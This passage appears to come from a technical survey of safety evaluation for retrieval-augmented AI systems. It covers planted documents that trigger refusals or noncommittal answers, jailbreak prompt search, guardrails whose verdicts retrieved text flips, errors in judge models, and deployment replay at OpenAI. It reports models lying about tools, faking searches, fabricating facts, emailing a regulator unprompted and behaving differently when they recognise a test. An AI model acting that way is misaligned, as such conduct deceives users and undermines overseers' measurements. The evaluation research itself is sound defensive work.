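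The attack plants a document that makes answering a harmless question seem dangerous or unlawful. The model may then refuse, because its safety training taught it to refuse in such cases. Developers train their models to avoid similar kinds of harm, so a text that makes one model refuse often works on others.

This is why a model can have a high refusal score and still have this weakness. A test made up of harmful requests doesn't show whether the model is good at recognising harm or merely quick to suspect it. A model that refuses at the first sign of risk will do well on the test, but an attacker can make it refuse by adding text that looks only slightly risky. Violent passages in religious texts caused over-refusal in much the same way, though nobody had planted them.

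Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block with planted text. The correlation comes from a small group of older models and doesn't prove that safety training causes this weakness. A model that judged the user's request separately from a document's claims about it could, in principle, refuse harmful requests and still resist blocking.

Some attacks don't cause refusals. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a paper from the ACL conference on language processing, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call soft failures, in which the model writes fluently about the subject but never commits to an answer. This usually happens because a planted document makes the sources appear to conflict. The attack exploits the model's tendency to hedge when uncertain, which developers encourage for the sake of honesty.

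Zhang and colleagues used questions that the system answered properly without the attack, and planted one document for each question. Across three question collections and three models (Llama 2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B), 79.9% to 98.5% of responses were soft failures, and at most 14.5% were outright refusals.

The figures also show separately how often the planted document was retrieved and how often it worked once retrieved. In one test on Natural Questions, it reached the top five for 97.8% of questions, and 96.7% of responses were soft failures, so it worked about 99% of the time once retrieved. Rewording the users' questions as a defence lowered the rates to 93.5% and 91.3%, but the document still worked about 98% of the time once retrieved.

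Fetching more documents didn't dilute the attack either. Mistral's soft-failure rate rose from 85.6% with four documents to 92.2% with ten.

Standard refusal and jailbreak classifiers detected almost none of the soft failures. A developer who monitored only the refusal and unsafe-response rates would think the system was working while it left nearly every targeted question unanswered. Detecting soft failures requires measuring whether the response contains an answer.

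### Jailbreak prompts that retrieval disrupts

An attacker without access to the store can still alter the question. An and colleagues tested two automated methods that search for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. One produces unreadable strings and the other readable text. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, they chose 50 harmful requests that the model refused both with and without documents. They ran each method five times per request, making 250 attempts per method on each model.

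The methods worked well on Llama-3-8B without documents. When An and colleagues sent the same prompts through the retrieval system, most failed, regardless of how many documents it fetched. The readable prompts failed slightly less often.

They then tuned new prompts with five documents in place, which they had retrieved for the original request and kept fixed. These prompts worked well as long as the documents stayed the same. But a live retriever searches with the whole query, including the added text, so it returned different documents and the success rate dropped. The new prompts still did better than those tuned without documents. Mistral showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

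Here the fixed-prompt result overstates how often a particular jailbreak would work in the product. The tuned prompts failed because they depended on the exact text around them, not because retrieval made the model more careful. Llama-3-8B in fact gave far more unsafe answers to plain harmful questions when it had documents. Retrieval can therefore lower the risk from one kind of request and raise it for another in the same model, and a developer can't use either result to correct the other.

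The reassurance also applies only to attackers who don't adapt. An and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tune a prompt to work with many sets of documents at once, but they did not try it. Nie and colleagues redesigned an attack for chunking and reranking, and it regained nearly all its effectiveness, which is a reason to expect adaptation to help here too.

### Keeping planted text out

A developer can try to lower either factor in the formula. In *ShieldRAG*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues try to lower the first by training a retriever to score documents for toxicity as well as relevance, so that it ranks toxic documents lower or discards them. In their main tests, planted toxic passages made up 0.05% of the store. The accuracy figures below are averages over four question collections, and the other figures are for Natural Questions.

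| Measure | No attack | Attack | Attack with ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a planted passage in the top five | – | 87.1% | 0% |
| Harmful answers or refusals, Llama-3-8B | – | 83.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers or refusals, GPT-4o | – | 19.3% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers, Llama-3-8B | 42.2% | 9.4% | 42.1% |
| Correct answers, GPT-4o | 63.3% | 57.1% | 64.7% |

The defence requires a retrained retriever and several thousand labelled examples. It also loses a little accuracy in some settings. On one collection, the right document was in the top five for 50.5% of questions, compared with 52.5% before the attack. The defence added less delay than having a language model check every document.

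ShieldRAG leaves the answering model unchanged, so a planted passage that gets past the retriever is as dangerous as before. Yang and colleagues designed it for toxic text, but nontoxic passages can cause false answers and soft failures. They did not test it against an attacker who writes passages to get around the new scores.

Defences against false facts have a more mixed record in Dahal and Xiong's tests. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. With one planted passage, it reduced endorsed false answers on HotpotQA from 35 to 11. Its effect on accuracy when no text is planted is unclear because, on 200 such questions, the judge could not decide whether 147 of the defended answers were correct, compared with 80 of the undefended ones.

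A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made matters worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61. But a similar warning stopped Gemini from following harmful advice in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. A test with only one planted passage would have missed this failure. Such detectors need a contrast between planted and genuine passages, which may disappear when planted text fills the prompt.

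### Why poisoned and ordinary contexts need separate estimates

The overall risk of a system that sometimes retrieves planted text is

R_deployed = (1 − π) · R_ordinary + π · R_poisoned

where π is the share of queries whose context contains planted text. As an invented example, let the ordinary risk be 1%, the poisoned risk 60% and π one in a thousand. The overall risk is then 1.06%. That average hides the attack almost completely, although anyone who asks a targeted question has a 60% chance of a bad answer. A test with planted text in half of its contexts would go wrong the other way and report 30.5%.

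A developer can estimate the ordinary risk from the contexts the system normally builds, but past use is a poor guide to π because attackers choose which questions to target and can change their methods when a defence appears. The poisoned risk also depends on the attack. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, the false answer appeared 60 times with one planted passage and 96 times with five, so a single figure for "poisoned contexts" has no clear meaning.

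Planted text that makes a system refuse to answer can make the system look safer. Most judges label refusals as safe, so the attack could lower the unsafe-response rate while users lose the answers they need.

Defences raise a similar problem. Dahal and Xiong ran every question four times, with and without planted text and with and without the defence. In the test of TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, they counted the answers that mentioned the attacker's claim.

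| Context | Without TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage | 60 | 60 |
| Difference | 43 | 31 |

The count with planted text did not change, but results on clean contexts got worse, so the damage attributable to poisoning fell by 12 cases on this measure.

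## Whether guardrails and judges stay reliable when retrieved text is present

Many products run a guardrail, a separate model that screens users' requests or the system's answers for harm. Evaluators use similar models as judges. Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, is used for both. If retrieved text changes a guardrail's verdicts, more harmful answers may reach users. If it changes a judge's verdicts, the measured risk can change when the real risk hasn't, or stay the same when the real risk has changed.

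Guardrail errors multiply the model's own:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model writes one) × P(guardrail passes it | model writes one)

Suppose that documents raise the first factor from 2% to 6% and the second from 20% to 40%. The risk to users rises sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.4%, although the model itself became only three times as harmful.

### Harmless documents can change a verdict

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they instructed to act as guardrails. Each guardrail judged the same item twice, once with five Wikipedia passages added to the user's request and once without them. A flip is a case in which the two verdicts differ:

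g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG) for a check of the request

g(x, y) ≠ g(x_RAG, y) for a check of the answer

Here g is the guardrail's verdict, x the request, x_RAG the request with the passages, and y the model's answer. Both checks use the same answer, so only a change in the surrounding text can flip the verdict.

The input verdicts flipped for an average of 10.9% of the 6,795 harmful requests (range 3% to 24%). The output verdicts flipped for 8.4% of the 54,179 answers from eight models (range 5% to 15%).

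Every request in this test was harmful, so the correct input verdict was always "unsafe". On average, 72% of the flips changed "unsafe" to "safe", and the rest corrected mistakes. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of requests, and about 90% of those flips were wrong, so the share of harmful requests it missed rose by about 24 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 19 percentage points.

The answers had no correct labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. They judged that 64% made the output worse. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, so the documents may have helped Llama Guard 3, though 30 cases leave a wide margin of error. In a larger set of 200 flips that included answers to harmless requests, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", and some of those would have blocked acceptable answers rather than let harm through.

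A guardrail's stability on requests did not reliably predict its stability on answers. Of the five guardrails, GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on answers.

### The effects of the documents, the request and the answer

One document was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B's output flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. Even when the flip rate is steady, the share of flips that are for the worse can grow. For Llama Guard 4's input flips, that share rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten.

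The relevance of the retrieved passages affected guardrails less consistently than it affected the models that write the answers. When She and colleagues replaced the passages with random ones, three guardrails flipped their judgments of requests less often and two flipped them more often. Switching from BM25 to a dense retriever generally reduced the flip rates, but many flips remained.

Whether a flip helped depended largely on the type of request. On 1,569 harmless requests that look dangerous, adding documents flipped the input verdict about 14% of the time, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to push the verdict towards "safe", which is right for a harmless request and wrong for a harmful one. A tester who used only harmless requests would therefore conclude that documents improve the guardrail.

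The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the answer. Gemma-7B's answers produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in GPT-oss-20B. If a judge sees the retrieved documents, a change in the ranking of models may therefore come partly from the judge.

She and colleagues tried two remedies. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. GPT-oss-20B often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. An instruction to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but it raised the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five input guardrails.

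A product can avoid input flips by sending the guardrail only what the user wrote. The guardrail then can't detect text planted in the documents, so the product would need a separate check for it.

### Three judges, three pictures of harm

Indira Saravanan and Fraser relied on the majority vote of three judges: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

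κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of responses on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall flag rate but flagged responses at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The correction matters because most responses are harmless, so two judges that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time.

Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all responses and WildGuard 19.6%, which gives an expected chance agreement (p_e) of about 0.72. Their kappa of 0.66 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 90% of responses, but both flagged only a little over half of the responses that at least one of them flagged. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48, which implies that in each pair, both judges flagged only about 40% of the responses that either one did.

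The disagreements follow the type of harm. The table shows the share of responses that each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

| Harm category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
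| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody labelled the responses by hand for harm. Still, ShieldGemma almost certainly misses fraud and financial crime, because it checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud fits none of these well. Llama Guard probably misses many responses about assault, since ShieldGemma and WildGuard each flagged about three times as many. WildGuard flagged about as many responses about chemical weapons as Llama Guard but far fewer than ShieldGemma, so it is harder to tell which judge is wrong.

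The choice of judge can determine which categories look dangerous. Cyberattacks were Llama Guard's second most flagged category and one of ShieldGemma's least flagged. A majority vote only partly helps, because ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so a fraudulent response counts as unsafe only if both other judges flag it.

The comparison between conditions was more consistent. All three judges broadly agreed on which kinds of documents made responses more harmful, even though their rates differed. But judges can miss the same harmful responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found responses that contained the requested harmful information but that most judges had not flagged, and they thought some of these should have been flagged. Such responses were most common when an article supplied the answer, so the judges may have understated the effect of retrieval.

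Their refusal classifier, a Claude model, agreed with human labels about 85% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the classifier labeled a response as a refusal and the people did not. Retrieval probably makes this mistake more likely. For example, a model might say that it had no documents on the subject and then answer from general knowledge. A classifier that relies only on the opening words would label that response as a refusal.

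Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to harmful requests, many of them disguised by jailbreaks. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, their accuracy was often close to 50%. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's.

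Those figures exaggerate how often judges fail in ordinary tests. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Their labels also can't show how much harm that first judge missed. None of the prompts included retrieved documents, but accuracy varied with the model and the type of prompt, so it could vary with retrieval too.

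### Failures that a judge missed

Liu and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, twice. In the first check, two people blindly labelled 320 answers from the comparison of demonstrations and documents. Measured against the final human labels, the judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers (its sensitivity) and cleared 98.9% of the others (its specificity).

In the second check, one person labelled 80 answers from the later experiments on message roles, system prompts and retrieval, again without knowing which condition each answer came from.

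| Condition | Misaligned according to the person | Misaligned according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, asked to continue the pattern | 11 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grok, asked to continue, assistant messages | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok, asked to continue, tool messages | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Attacks without a protective system message | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Retrieved documents, asked to continue | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
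| Neutral or protected prompts | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

The judge missed 20 of the 34 failures, all of them in conditions designed to bring out bad behaviour. It raised no false alarms. Its perfect score for retrieved documents is weak evidence of its reliability, because Liu and colleagues picked those seven answers from ones the judge had already flagged.

The sample can't give a reliable estimate of the judge's sensitivity under these conditions. It is small, relies on one rater, and includes ten difficult answers chosen because the judge had not counted them as misaligned. But even if all ten were failures, the judge missed at least ten more among the randomly chosen answers. Its high sensitivity with demonstrations evidently did not carry over to the new prompts.

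One possible reason is that incoherent answers count as not misaligned. In the first check, the judge excluded more answers for incoherence than the people did.

These errors don't weaken Liu and colleagues' main conclusion. The judge missed failures in conditions where the reported failure rates were already high but none in the neutral conditions, so the true gaps are probably larger than the published ones.

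### How a judge can create or hide a gap

If R is the true share of harmful answers, the share that a judge reports is

R_measured = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term counts the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when either quantity changes between a fixed prompt and a prompt with retrieved documents.

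| Invented case | True risk, fixed → deployed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real rise disappears | 10% → 20% | 90% → 45% | 98% → 98% | 10.8% → 10.6% |
| A fall appears from nothing | 10% → 10% | 90% → 45% | 98% → 98% | 10.8% → 6.3% |
| A rise appears from nothing | 1% → 1% | 90% → 90% | 99% → 95% | 1.9% → 5.9% |

For models that rarely give harmful answers, specificity matters most, because even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are harmful answers.

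A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one appear more vulnerable than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

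R = (R_measured + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the table's first case, the correction turns the measured deployed risk of 10.6% into the correct value, (0.106 − 0.02)/0.43 = 20%. But a tester who measured sensitivity only under the fixed prompt would divide by 0.88 and get 9.8%. The result would then look more trustworthy but still hide the doubling of risk.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real judges. The study compared two models on the correctness of their exam answers rather than on safety, but the same formula applies. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With Mistral Large judging biology answers, it was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same error rates for both models in biology could produce a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction.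 A denominator of 0.09 also magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold.

### Checking the judge under each kind of prompt

Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's error rates for each model being compared, both with and without retrieved documents. People should label the answers without knowing which condition produced them. They should include some answers that the judge cleared as well as some that it flagged, because labeling only flagged answers would not show what the judge missed.

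A simple random sample is inefficient for estimating sensitivity. If 10% of answers are harmful, 100 random answers contain only about ten harmful ones. If a guardrail or judge catches nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 60% to 98%.

Sampling the flagged and cleared answers separately works better. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the answers in one condition, and human reviewers find harm in 90 of 100 sampled flagged answers and 2 of 100 sampled cleared ones. The estimated true risk is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 2% = 10.8%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity is 9/10.8, or about 83%. The two missed cases strongly affect the sensitivity estimate, so the sample of cleared answers should be as large as the budget allows.

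An evaluator can test a judge's stability without human labels by running it on the same answers with and without the retrieved documents in its prompt and counting how often its verdict changes, as She and colleagues did. A judge that rarely changes its verdict may still be inaccurate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend using several judges along with human oversight. Reporting each judge's results by harm category would reveal a gap like ShieldGemma's on fraud, which an overall average hides.

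The product's guardrail needs its own test, with the same text in its prompt as in use. The test should include both harmful and harmless requests, since documents that make a guardrail block fewer harmless requests may also make it miss more harmful ones.

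## How well replayed real conversations predict behaviour after release

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the requests, the documents or both. A developer whose product is already in use can take them from its records instead. Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model will behave after release by replaying real past conversations through it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this and compares its forecasts with the rates it measured after release.

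### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that OpenAI plans to replace model Y with model X. The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including the sampled message, and deletes everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply in a software environment that imitates the real product.
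3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't tracking yet.
4. A grader, here GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies for each tracked behaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from X, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

If a user asked for a recipe, then for half the quantities, and then where to buy saffron, a replay from the third message would keep the first two answers from Y, another model, and have X write only the third. In early experiments, simulating several turns instead did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

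Replay draws each query q and its context c together from the records, so evaluators don't have to guess the P(c|q) in the formula for deployed risk when the context is conversation history.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, 11 of which concern harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned, concern honesty.

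The same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate, so a failure it misses in both places doesn't count as a forecasting error. The results show how well replay predicts the grader's verdicts on real traffic, which may differ from the true rates.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gave 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of these cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

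Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten large changes, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, a small difference. Still, a test that can't detect extremist content has a real defect, because such content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although it remained rare.

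Replay and Challenging Prompts both use real conversations and differ mainly in which ones they select. Replay's advantage is therefore evidence for using a representative sample instead of a collection of hard cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving each query its own context, and the study included no forecast from a fixed-prompt evaluation.

### How common will it be?

Across 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

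The high correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because some of the behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

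Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed count:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies sampled after release and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower is better. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed.

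The table shows some of the successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

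Replay predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the no-change forecast missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

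Replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't take full advantage of this pattern, because nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

Replay can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch other problems, because it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they identified in hindsight.

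The researchers improved their software and revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison data, which raised the p-value for replay's advantage over rates estimated from Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. They do not present that result as confirmatory.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic test environment?

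A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4) the real rate after release. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

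The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the first bracket, only the source of the conversations changes, so it measures the shift in what users ask. The second bracket compares replayed and real replies to the same population of conversations, so it measures the mismatch in the environment. If using older conversations doubled the forecast rate and the mismatch in the environment halved it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

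The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the live product's software, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, measured on GPT-5.5. Several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the software had since changed too much.

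The shift in conversations may have been small because one model replaced a similar one in the same product. A new type of tool or data source could change users' questions much more than this did. Even with a single model, rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The most recent conversations may therefore be the best sample.

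A replay of a retrieval system also has to reproduce the documents, because the prefix ends with the user's message and the search happens afterwards. If a web page has changed since then, or the new model words its search differently, the model will read different documents from those it would have read in use. OpenAI names web searches and local files as hard to replay for this reason. The error could be large, since all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* gave harmful information several times as often when an article contained it. A replay whose searches returned nothing could make such a model look much safer than it is.

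In the main study, Williams and colleagues also left out much of the traffic that would be most informative about retrieval. They excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They also excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how well replayed conversations would predict the behaviour of an assistant that searches a company's files.

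### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may change a file or a database. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' replies.

Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave it four aids: the original conversation with its tool results, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. The realism win rate is how often the judge picked the simulated ending, so 50% means it could not tell them apart. The rate was 11.6% without the aids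 and 49.5% with all four.

The researchers tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds while also improving the judge, so another judge might find differences that this one missed. In OpenAI's two later system cards, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the win rates were 42% and 42.6%. The aids also work less well when the new model departs greatly from the old conversation, because that conversation contains fewer of the replies needed.

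Some evidence suggests that forecasts from replayed conversations match behaviour after release. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. When OpenAI monitored that work, it saw increases similar in size to those predicted, though it gives no figures for the comparison.

A developer of a retrieval system could adapt these aids by keeping dated copies of the document store and a log of past searches with their results, so the simulator would rarely need to invent a document. Codex tasks are a reasonable model for retrieval because much of the work is finding and reading files, but the evidence comes from software engineers at one company.

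### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats collected. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

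Replayed conversations are useful for a rough estimate but a poor basis for choosing between similar models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and ranked them separately on each behaviour. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57.

Replayed WildChat conversations were least accurate at predicting six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour in general, perhaps because they calculated the averages differently, so the finding that these errors were larger is more reliable than the exact ratio. These six behaviours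 are also the failures that matter most for honesty in a retrieval system.

The weakness is unsurprising, because the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and about two thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages. Tool use and long tasks are largely absent, and replaying a chat with a new model doesn't add the documents a company's assistant would have fetched.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

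A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so its safety score might not hold in real use even if the test documents were realistic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, by OpenAI's account, 5.1% of replayed ones. In its reasoning, it often cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

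The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics. None consisted of plain harmful requests like those in HarmBench, so these figures don't show how easily models recognise a standard refusal test. A model that can spot a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted. In the two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

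Replay may be losing some of this advantage in tasks that use tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% figure because several models produced the original traffic, but that doesn't explain the more than threefold difference between Astra and Sol.

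Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay and Sol received 73. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had stated a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the difference, but unstated suspicion still could, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than that of earlier models.

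### Making invented tests look real

Replay can't produce situations that users have not yet created, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so evaluators still need invented scenarios for rare and serious failures. Many use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates the user and the tools for the model being tested.

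*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make these audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move, and a copy of the tested model criticises them over two rounds and picks the most realistic. DISH runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tool descriptions are genuine. The table shows how often the tested model judged an audit to be more realistic than a real conversation.

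| Model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them in coding audits helped more, but every result is far below 50%, partly because the scenarios are unusual. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best result from either method alone was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so an invented environment was recognisable even when the task was real.

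Making the audits more realistic changed the behaviour they found. In ordinary audits, the harm was usually stated openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined audits, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet often went along with it after noting the problem in its reasoning. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet, Opus 4.8 and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits rarely created the circumstances that provoked it.

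The refined audits were more realistic, but they also drifted from the situations they were supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. An evaluator studying how a model treats dangerous retrieved text could get a believable audit that contains less of that text.

### Replay in a system that retrieves for every query

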